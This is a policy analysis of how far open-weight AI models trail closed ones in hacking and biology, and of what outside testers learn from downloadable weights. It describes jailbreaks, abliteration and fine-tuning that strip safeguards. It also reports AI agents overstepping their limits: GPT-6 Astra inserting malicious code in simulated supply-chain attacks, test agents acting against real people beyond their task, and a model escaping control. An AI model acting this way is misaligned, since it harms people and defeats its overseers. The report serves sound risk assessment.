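The choice of tests can make the gap disappear. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that this beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest closed models on sale. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws, and it did less well in longer attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the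 security firm Irregular found it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, but it was still behind the leading models.

Developers can prepare for public tests, which makes their models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post adds that private tests can overstate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a host that runs a model badly makes it look weaker than it is.

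The Decoder suggests a reason why Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking. A US government adviser accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from a stronger model, Claude, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about hacking. If this is right, filters on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones. The pattern doesn't hold for GLM-5.2, though. CAISI judged it similar to a model from December 2025 overall but to one from February 2026 in hacking, so it was about two months closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

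The gap also shows no clear trend. The gap AISI measured in hacking ability narrowed between 2025 and July 2026. Over a similar period, the dated list in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows the gap in general ability going from three months to four. In December 2026 AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new and better-protected networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

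But the danger can grow even if the gap stays constant, because open and closed models both keep improving. Lyptus Research measures a model's hacking skill by how long a human would need for the tasks it can do. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*, Lyptus found that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models trail closed ones by about the same time, which is a coincidence. On those figures, open-weight models can do hacking tasks half as long as the best closed models can. If progress sped up while the gap stayed at 5.7 months, the difference in skill would grow, and defenders would have to prepare for a larger jump in each interval.

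### The part of the lead that nobody sees

All these measurements start when a developer releases or announces a closed model. The developer has already had the model for some time by then, since it must test the model before release and often uses it internally. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. Mozilla was working with an early version of Mythos Preview before most people had heard of it, and the experimental model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release.

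Suppose a developer finishes training a model 60 days before announcing it, and an open-weight equal appears 143 days after the announcement. The developer has a lead of 203 days, but everyone else has only 143 days to prepare. The first 60 days help outsiders only if the developer uses that time on their behalf, for instance by telling software companies about flaws in their products.

Keeping the most dangerous models from the public for longer, as is commonly proposed, gives a developer more time to find flaws and warn people about them. But if the company keeps using the model for its own research, the distance between what exists and what outsiders can examine grows. The measured gap between closed and open-weight models doesn't show this growth because it is counted from public release. A developer could correct this without releasing the model by announcing test results when training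 finishes. The public would then know what is coming, and the gap would be measured from that date.

Some publishers of open weights already give such notice. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before it released the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published the weights in November. These periods are short but have a definite end, whereas anyone preparing in April for an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview had to guess when it would arrive.

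### Firefox repairs and the time defenders need

A gap of four or five months is long compared with the time some defensive work takes. Mozilla and Google, for example, now update their browsers every week. But an Epoch AI study, summarised in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry et al., 2026), shows that even a week can be too long once attackers have a capable open-weight model.

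Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a repair when Mozilla adds it to the public code. Users don't receive the repair until the next update, and in the meantime it can reveal the flaw to attackers. Exploiting the flaw during this interval used to take a lot of expertise and time. The Epoch researchers tested whether GLM-5.3 could do it by itself, in an offline copy of the real situation, with only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out. They allowed up to 48 hours per version.

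GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computation, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers also spent more than $100,000 preparing and testing the set-up, and a real attacker would have to pay some of that. No host, including Z.ai, blocked the work. A similar effort against Chrome, which also cost around $100,000, failed. The researchers reported a flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

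With weekly updates, a repair that enters the public code just after one release waits almost seven days for the next. If an attacker needs between half a day and two days to exploit the flaw, users are exposed for most of that week. The capability gap doesn't affect this calculation, because once the weights are public, defenders have only hours to get a repair to users.

The gap can give software companies time to change how they release security repairs. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs out of the public code until they are ready to ship, and shortening the time between test and finished versions. A well-run company can make such changes in a few months, and can also fix old flaws in that time. Every public repair hints at the flaw it fixes. Repairs that reached users before 28 August did them no harm, but later ones started a race to install them before anyone running GLM-5.3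 could exploit the flaws. Finding thousands of flaws under Project Glasswing helps defenders most if the repairs went out before the open-weight equal arrived.

Most organisations are slower than a browser maker. Papadatos, a critic of open release, points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang does. A hospital may run equipment whose maker no longer supplies updates, and it has to test the updates it does receive so that nothing fails during treatment.

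### Whether the head start was needed

In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level of skill, its weights had been public for over a month, and little had visibly changed. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trouble. A series of critical flaws then emerged in widely used software, including PHP, the language behind much of the web. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (30 October 2026), Lambert largely stands by his argument but admits that he is nervous about it.

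GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview and other closed models to find flaws. An open release in April would have given attackers the same skill before defenders had fixed any of those flaws. So even without October's news, this one case can't show whether September was quiet because people had exaggerated the danger or because the preparation had worked.

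The attacks of autumn 2026, in which many attackers used cheap models against old weaknesses, give a different reason to doubt that the gap between closed and open-weight models is a useful measure. Saxe had predicted something similar in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, arguing that no single difficult task holds most criminals back, so a private assistant that helps with many ordinary tasks may change their business more than a brilliant one they can't get. If he is right, the important date is when the first good-enough model becomes downloadable, and its distance from the best closed model is a poor guide to that date.

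Anthropic's tests suggest that once an open-weight model matches a closed one, people can get the same capabilities with safeguards that are easier to bypass. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, but AISI and CAISI also found it easy to bypass the safeguards of the Chinese models they examined. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can also benefit from the open-weight model's capabilities.

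### How much time is enough

Whether a gap is long enough depends on who has to act. A rough calculation is:

**time to spare = gap − time until defenders learn of the danger − time they need to act**

The gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 was 143 days. A browser maker that was warned on the first day and needed a week to ship a repair had 136 days to spare. A hospital that was warned the same day but needed 18 months to replace its old equipment would have been about 13 months short. Even with two or three more months, it would have needed a different kind of protection, such as disconnecting the equipment from the internet, which takes days.

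A gap of a few months gives useful warning for software whose makers can fix it and distribute the fix quickly, provided the closed developer says early what its model can do. A government can also use that time to issue advice or arrange access for more defenders. The gap is too short to replace old systems or pass most laws, and far too short to develop biological defences, which can take years.

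The length of the gap is irrelevant for some dangers. An open-weight model may be the first to acquire a skill, especially if its developer trains for that skill, as Z.ai did, in which case no closed model will have given any warning. A new technique may improve weights that people already have. A model that escapes control inside the company that built it, as OpenAI's did in July, can do damage before either kind of release.

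The gap also depends on decisions that a few companies could reverse. If DeepSeek withholds its most dangerous models, as it was considering in December, the gap will widen even if matching closed models gets no harder. It may shrink just as suddenly if another company publishes a model on the day it finishes training. Defenders therefore do better to plan for the shorter estimates, because being ready three months late is much worse than being ready three months early.

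Organisations can at least use the measurements to decide when to start repairs. By October 2026 the best closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171 on Epoch's hacking index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. If open-weight models continue to trail by four to seven months, anyone will be able to download a model of that strength between February and May 2027. An organisation that needs half a year for repairs would have to start them based on the closed models' results, before tests of any open-weight model have confirmed the danger.

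## What outside researchers learn from downloadable weights

Organisations that use test results from closed models to plan their repairs depend on a few testers, because only the developer and the people it admits can run such a model with its filters off. Anyone with enough hardware can examine an open-weight model, and the signatories of Microsoft's open letter expect this larger group to find dangers sooner. By the end of 2026, outsiders had published enough about open-weight models, and a few invited testers enough about closed ones, to check that expectation by comparing the two.

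### Which research needs the weights

Researchers can do a good deal of safety research with only an account for a hosted model. They can send it a thousand harmful requests and count the refusals, or look for jailbreaks. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

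| What the researcher wants to know | Least access that is enough |
|---|---|
| Does the public version refuse harmful requests? | An ordinary account |
| What could the model do for someone who got past its filters? | The weights, or a version with the filters off, which only the developer can supply |
| What does harmful fine-tuning do to it? | The weights; a developer's fine-tuning service allows limited experiments |
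| What happens inside it as it answers? | The weights |
| Does last year's result still hold for the same model? | A saved copy of the weights |

Filters and refusals make a model's skill harder to measure, because testers can't tell whether a model that declines a task could have done it. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, couldn't finish its hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model consistently refused. With open weights, testers can remove the refusals themselves. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tools for measuring what open-weight models can do after someone has tampered with their safeguards.

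Some closed developers let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, and Casper and colleagues cite several studies that used such services to undo the model's safeguards. But the developer can inspect and reject the training examples, and the more effective these controls are, the less outside researchers can learn about the model's worst-case behavior.

Outside researchers need a model's weights, or the developer's help, to study its internal workings. With the weights, they can record the activity inside the model while it computes an answer, then change part of that activity and see how the answer changes. This may matter most for loss of control, because a model that recognises a test can behave well during it, and its answers alone may not reveal this. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1 as a near-frontier model that independent safety researchers could study because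 its weights were public.

Anyone can do this work in principle, but their hardware limits which models they can study. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips that are among Nvidia's most expensive. A university group with a few older chips has to use smaller models.

### What outsiders found in GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026. It published no safety framework for the model and no results on hacking, so outsiders supplied the first figures. Nine days later, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found the model about as good as leading US models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Graphistry also suggested, without confirmation, that Z.ai had trained the model on answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

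CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed on 8 July. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking but was well behind the leading closed models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%.

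The assessment also corrected Z.ai's exaggerated claim that the model's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private so that no developer could train for it, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Such corrections also help with early warning, because defenders who respond to inflated claims have less time for accurate ones.

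CAISI's findings on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a jailbreak. But it refused none of 10 tasks that required it to build a working attack step by step. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the US models did, though less often than other Chinese models. None of the publicly known tricks for hijacking an AI agent, such as hiding instructions in an email that the agent reads, succeeded against it.

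SaferAI's evaluation found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology, according to The Next Web. The model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (biology that can serve medicine or weapons). SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A slightly weaker model that helps with everything may be more dangerous than a stronger one that often refuses.

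The wording of the tasks probably explains most of the apparent disagreement between SaferAI and CAISI about how readily GLM-5.2 refuses. The requests it refused in CAISI's tests stated a criminal purpose, while the attack-building tasks looked like ordinary security work. Criminals don't need to state their purpose, so SaferAI's result and CAISI's 10 tasks are the better guide to what the model would do for them.

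It is unclear whether Z.ai already knew how readily its model would help an attacker. The company could have run similar tests before the release, and it didn't answer journalists' questions. Either way, Z.ai had not told the public about the danger, and outsiders did so within about three weeks of the release. With the next model, GLM-5.3, Z.ai gave the warning itself. It had deliberately trained that model to find flaws, so it had good reason to expect the result.

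The weights were useful in these tests mainly because they removed Z.ai's control over who could test the model and how. CAISI could download the model without permission, keep its private test questions on its own machines, and test the model as an attacker would get it, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its own service. Most of the tests did not strictly require the weights, since an account with Z.ai's service would have revealed much the same skills.

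CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place, although it could have used the weights to remove them. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### Models with their safeguards removed

Many people remove the refusals from downloadable models. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper said that a search of Hugging Face for "uncensored" and "abliterated" turned up some 7,000 models that people had altered to have no safeguards. Abliteration is a popular technique that finds the pattern of internal activity accompanying a refusal and removes it from the weights. It applies the same kind of research that safety researchers do on a model's internal workings.

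The figure of 7,000 shows that the alteration is easy and in demand, but it is a poor measure of danger. The search counts labels, so it can include several versions of one model, and it misses any model whose owner didn't publish it or gave it an innocent name. Someone who alters a model to commit a crime has little reason to upload the result. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss alone.

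Tests of safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning support the prediction that many examiners find more problems. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of new safeguards often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack these safeguards, the best last for several hundred fine-tuning steps and many fail within dozens. Each step adjusts the weights slightly after the model has seen a small batch of examples. Safeguards that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

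Outsiders found a weakness that the inventors had missed, and they could do so only because they were free to fine-tune the models. A developer that believed the original figures might have released a dangerous model, expecting the safeguards to hold. However, the warning was about the safeguards and did not show what any particular model could do.

The most promising defence is to filter dangerous material out of the data before training. In 2025 researchers from AISI, Oxford and the nonprofit EleutherAI removed much of the text about biological hazards from a model's training data. The model resisted harmful fine-tuning about ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods, which are applied after the main training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

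When OpenAI researchers tested a filter of this kind on gpt-oss, it was ineffective, so the details of the filtering evidently matter. A model can also look up what a filter removed. The filtered model from 2025 could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers put a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer into its prompt. Casper and colleagues don't know whether filtering can work for hacking, because attacking software takes largely the same knowledge as defending it.

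A tenfold improvement may also provide little extra protection. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If so, extra steps would deter hardly anyone, and filtering would help mainly if attackers struggled to collect the dangerous material the developer left out. Nobody has established how hard that is, but it is probably harder in biology than in hacking, where tutorials and published attacks are plentiful.

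### What the weights can't show

Outside researchers who study open-weight models see abilities that closed models had months earlier. GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February, so any alarming ability in it had probably existed for four months. During this delay, researchers can miss some dangerous skills entirely. Kimi K3 never took full control of the target on ExploitBench, although the leading US models often did, so someone who had examined only open-weight models would have concluded that AI couldn't yet do this.

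The delay matters less for findings about how models work in general. In 2023, researchers used small open-weight models to compute jailbreak strings that also worked on the much more capable GPT-4. Researchers can therefore find a flaw that many models share in a weak model first, but not a new skill that depends on a model's strength.

A published model's skills can also improve after outsiders have tested it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai produced GLM-5.3's improvements in coding and agent work entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. It published the new weights 73 days after the old ones. In the meantime, others who had downloaded GLM-5.2 could have attempted something similar if they had enough computing power and good training tasks. CAISI's July scores accurately described the weights Z.ai had released, but didn't show how far someone could develop them.

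Examining weights also doesn't reveal who is using them. CAISI could establish that GLM-5.2 would help build an attack, but not whether anyone had asked it to. Researchers can compare weights to partly reconstruct which published models descend from which. This would help investigators who find an unfamiliar model on a seized server, but it doesn't reveal copies that never leave private machines.

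Flaws that outsiders find in open-weight models are also harder to repair. Google and xAI can patch the weaknesses that FAR.AI found. OpenAI also reruns old jailbreaks against GPT-6 Astra to make sure that earlier repairs still work. Z.ai can't patch copies of GLM-5.2 that people run privately.

Outsiders' findings could still improve the next model. Z.ai said it would use its two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. But Anthropic's researchers got past them with simple techniques, so CAISI's public criticism in July had not led to safeguards that were hard to bypass.

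### Lending a closed model to outsiders

A developer can let outsiders examine a model without publishing its weights. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra this way from 10 to 13 November 2026, before OpenAI released it. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were switched off, so the results show what the model can do rather than what customers would get.

AISI had spent five months building the test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its earlier networks contained a weak path for the model to find. This one had none, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

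| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before. A setup error had given them more initial access than AISI intended, and nobody was defending the network. Even so, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of the network, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

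No open-weight model could have given this warning in November, because none was as capable. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking, its most serious category, when it launched the model in mid-November. AISI, which has no product to sell, confirmed the risk. That confirmation may matter a good deal to an organisation deciding whether to spend money on repairs, which might otherwise dismiss the developer's rating as advertising.

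An earlier AISI test came closer to revealing something a developer might not have known. After the Hugging Face attack, AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would also attack systems outside its assigned task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the test, which took place before the model's public release and with its cyber filters off. Other language models simulated the outside world so that no action could reach a real system. GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It made such attacks in 29.2% of the simulations, a higher rate than for two earlier OpenAI models (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

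OpenAI already knew that its models could behave this way, but AISI added a comparison showing that the newer model was worse. AISI published this on 28 September, when OpenAI would presumably have preferred to report progress. The percentage describes scenarios that AISI chose, so it isn't a forecast of behaviour in ordinary use.

Inviting more than one tester is useful because each measures different things. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At evading detection, it scored 52% and its predecessor 51%. Irregular concluded that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, while AISI saw it take over a hardened network every time. AISI's network had no defenders, which may explain the difference. If so, watching a network for intruders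 is still worthwhile, which defenders could not have learned from AISI's result alone.

### Who decides

The developer decides who may test a closed model, when, and with which safeguards off. CAISI obtained versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their filters, and a version of Mythos Preview, which was not on sale. SaferAI had to abandon its hacking test of Opus 4.7 because of refusals. Governments and a few chosen firms can therefore measure what a closed model can do, while a nonprofit without special access mostly measures how well the model's safeguards work.

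The developer can also attach conditions to what an invited tester publishes, or decline to invite that tester again. AISI doesn't appear intimidated in its reports on Astra, but Zero Energy was an easy case because the outcome matched OpenAI's own rating. A result that the developer disputes would be a better test of independence. Someone who has downloaded a model doesn't face this pressure and can publish whenever the work is ready.

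Invited testers can examine a model earlier than researchers who wait for its weights. AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its public release, when OpenAI could still have changed its plans. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came out 22 days after the weights, when nobody could withdraw them. The public also had to wait for AISI's results, which appeared about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. Z.ai and Moonshot have since given testers access before publishing weights, too.

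Relying on a few testers for independent information about closed models is risky, because the public loses one of those sources when a tester pauses its work. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people, well beyond their task. It stopped its most dangerous hacking tests until it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume.

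Open weights let more groups test a model, which raises the chance of finding a danger and lets testing continue when one group stops. But if a government institute with expert help can lose control of a hacking test, some of these groups will too, and most will have less money to spend on containment.

American policy currently favours early testing of closed models. The Next Web reports that the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking capabilities of certain closed frontier models. The framework reportedly doesn't yet cover open models. Because it is voluntary, a developer can still keep a model to itself, as OpenAI did with the experimental model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

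## Biological weapons, where the first visible attack may be the disaster

Criminals carry out cyberattacks every day, so people who test a model's hacking skill can compare their results with real attacks. Attempts at biological terrorism are rare, and a single release of a contagious agent could kill millions of people. This makes biology the hardest case for anyone who would wait for a warning shot before restricting open weights. Ryan Greenblatt and Scott Alexander both considered this problem and still decided, for different reasons, against campaigning for restrictions.

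### Greenblatt's cost-benefit argument

Greenblatt wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* in 2025, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had said it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, make weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt estimated that if models that really had this ability became downloadable, about 100,000 more people would die each year, on average, than if only closed models had it and good safeguards kept them from helping with weapons.

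Most of that average comes from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. Greenblatt puts the death toll of COVID-19 at around 30 million and thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". The figures don't quite fit together:

**100,000 ÷ 30,000,000 = 0.33%**

An added chance of 0.1% would mean 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 would require an added chance of about 0.33%, or an average pandemic that kills about 100 million people. He may have had larger pandemics in mind, since he stresses that death tolls vary enormously and that one attack could inspire others. The threefold difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, which depends heavily on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. A commenter calculated from the record since 1900 that epidemics and pandemics kill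 about 2.4 million people in an average year at today's population, so Greenblatt's figure would add about 4%.

If the added chance of a pandemic is 0.33% a year, there is a 97% chance that a decade passes without an extra one. Several quiet years after a release would therefore be almost no evidence that Greenblatt was wrong.

Greenblatt values the lives at $1 million to $10 million each, including the wider economic damage, for a total cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that publishing the weights has ordinary benefits that large beyond those of offering the same model as a service. On those grounds alone, he would consider the release harmful.

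He thinks the effect on AI takeover changes the result. He puts the chance of takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, counting takeover and other causes. Open weights could reduce this danger by allowing safety research outside the companies. They could also make the public more aware of what AI can do, which might help prevent people from using AI to stage a coup.

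On Greenblatt's numbers, a year of open release would save more lives than it took if it reduced the expected toll by more than one part in 16,000. Twenty percent of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people, and 100,000 deaths is that fraction of it. An equally small effect in the other direction would matter just as much. Greenblatt notes that open weights may also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. If this harm slightly outweighed the help to safety research, open release would raise the expected toll as well as causing the 100,000 deaths. Nobody can measure an effect of one part in 16,000, so the argument depends on a judgment about its direction.

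Greenblatt says the benefits would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. By late 2026 most outside researchers still couldn't test closed models with the filters off.

His conclusion is cautious. He calls open release at this level "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit and won't campaign for it. He also thinks people who mainly fear takeover shouldn't campaign against it, because they would be spending political influence to stop something that probably helps them. They should instead press companies to keep their safety promises and test their models properly. He would probably oppose open release of models that could do any of the following:

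- speed up AI research significantly, perhaps making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast;
- copy themselves and keep running without human help;
- significantly speed up research into new biological weapons, though he is less sure about this one.

The leading closed models may be close to the threshold for AI research. The Center for AI Safety reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed a letter noting that some companies may be close to fully automating AI research. If open-weight models keep following closed models within months, Greenblatt's own reasoning would soon count against publishing the strongest open-weight models.

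### Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, starts from the poor record of bioterrorists. The median attack on Wikipedia's list of non-state biological attacks killed no one, and the list leaves out plotters whom police caught before they released anything. The classic agents, such as anthrax, are hard to use on a large scale.

He then argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. For example, someone mailing anthrax letters might kill two people instead of one. Once investigators find that AI helped, he expects the government to panic and "ban everything". He can't imagine the government doing nothing while attackers wipe out whole towns every week.

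The median is a poor guide to this danger, because nearly all the expected deaths in Greenblatt's estimate come from one very unusual event. A run of failed attacks does not rule out a small chance of a pandemic.

Alexander's example also concerns an agent that doesn't spread from person to person, so a slightly better attack kills slightly more people. An attempt with a contagious agent may fail completely and go unnoticed, or it may start an outbreak that grows without further help from the attacker. Doubling such an attacker's effectiveness could mean raising the chance of success from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. That wouldn't show in any single attempt, so the government would have nothing to react to.

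Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument to his own view is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no attempted attacks between the time AI makes attackers twice as effective and the time it makes them a thousand times as effective. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that even if it doesn't, he expects AI-assisted hacking to get people's attention.

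Events in 2026 only weakly support the reply about hacking. The attacks that autumn did not lead to a general ban on open-weight models, though they may have prompted DeepSeek to consider withholding its most dangerous models.

More frequent attacks would give more warning, but they could also be part of the disaster. Greenblatt worries that heavy media coverage of a few early incidents could lead people to imitate AI-assisted bioterrorism, as they do mass shootings. A small attack that alarmed the government would then also publicize the method to future attackers.

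### The chance of a warning in time

A standard formula shows how much the rarity of attacks matters. If small attacks happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, and:

**chance of at least one attack = 1 − e^(−rate × time)**

Suppose AI makes a catastrophic attack feasible four months after the first AI-assisted attacks. If there is one visible small attack a year on average, the expected number in those four months is one third, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1/3), or 28%. With twelve a year, the expected number is four and the chance is 98%.

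These rates and the four-month window are invented. The last two columns of the table each add a complication. In the first of them, the government needs two months to act, so only an attack in the first two months gives warning in time. In the second, investigators connect only one attack in four with AI.

| Visible small attacks a year | Any attack in four months | Attack early enough to leave two months to act | Any attack that investigators trace to AI |
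|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 15% | 8% |
| 2 | 49% | 28% | 15% |
| 12 | 98% | 86% | 63% |

If AI doubled the number of attacks from one a year to two, as Alexander's reply suggests it might, the chance of any warning within a four-month window would still be only about even. Reaching 90% would take seven attacks a year. Imitation lowers the chance further, because attacks that inspire each other come in clusters with long quiet periods between them. For the same yearly average, a four-month window is more likely to contain no attack.

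Cybercrime resembles the bottom row, or may be far more common still. As Alexander says, criminals hack hundreds of people every day. An attempt costs little, can make money and often shows within hours whether it worked, so attackers try again with each new model. Even if investigators traced only one attack in a hundred to AI, they would soon have many examples. Biological attacks resemble the top row, or may be even rarer. Few people want to carry one out, preparation takes a long time and brings no income, and a failed attempt may leave no victim to report it.

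The chance of a warning depends as much on the length of the window as on the rate of visible attacks, and assuming a window of four months may be unfair to Alexander. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, so AI would have to double attackers' effectiveness every two weeks. The closest measured rate of progress is for hacking, where Lyptus Research found a doubling every 5.7 months. If attackers' effectiveness in biology grew at that pace, nine doublings would take more than four years, and even one visible attack a year would give a 99% chance of a warning.

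So Alexander is probably right if AI's help to bioterrorists grows smoothly. But it may grow in jumps, because an attack takes many steps and failing at any one of them ruins it. A model that helps with every step but one leads to no attack, and the next model may help with the missing step. Laboratory evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on how likely such jumps are.

### How much models help people without training

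The best evidence on physical laboratory work comes from a trial by the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants worked alone, without a teacher, on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories use in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off.

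Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction. The models seemed to help with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with them and 55% without. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

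The trial counts against the fear that a 2025 chatbot could give anyone a virologist's skills. It is less reassuring about what beginners can do without AI. Nine of 153 beginners finished the central tasks in eight weeks without a teacher, and five of those nine had no AI. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials without attracting attention, and would be handling something far more dangerous, but might have more than eight weeks.

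Tests on computers gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners who used models were about four times as accurate as beginners who used only the internet. Beginners with models also outscored experts without them on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than when beginners used them, so the beginners were not getting all the help the models could give.

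People often explain the difference by tacit knowledge, meaning skills that come from practice and are hard to write down. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another cause, which is that the models often gave wrong advice. Their team, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, read the trial participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before joining them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

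This suggests how a jump could happen. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. If better advice had given all of them a workable plan, and they had succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who had one, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A single correction to the models might therefore nearly double the success rate at one step, without an attack in between to reveal the change.

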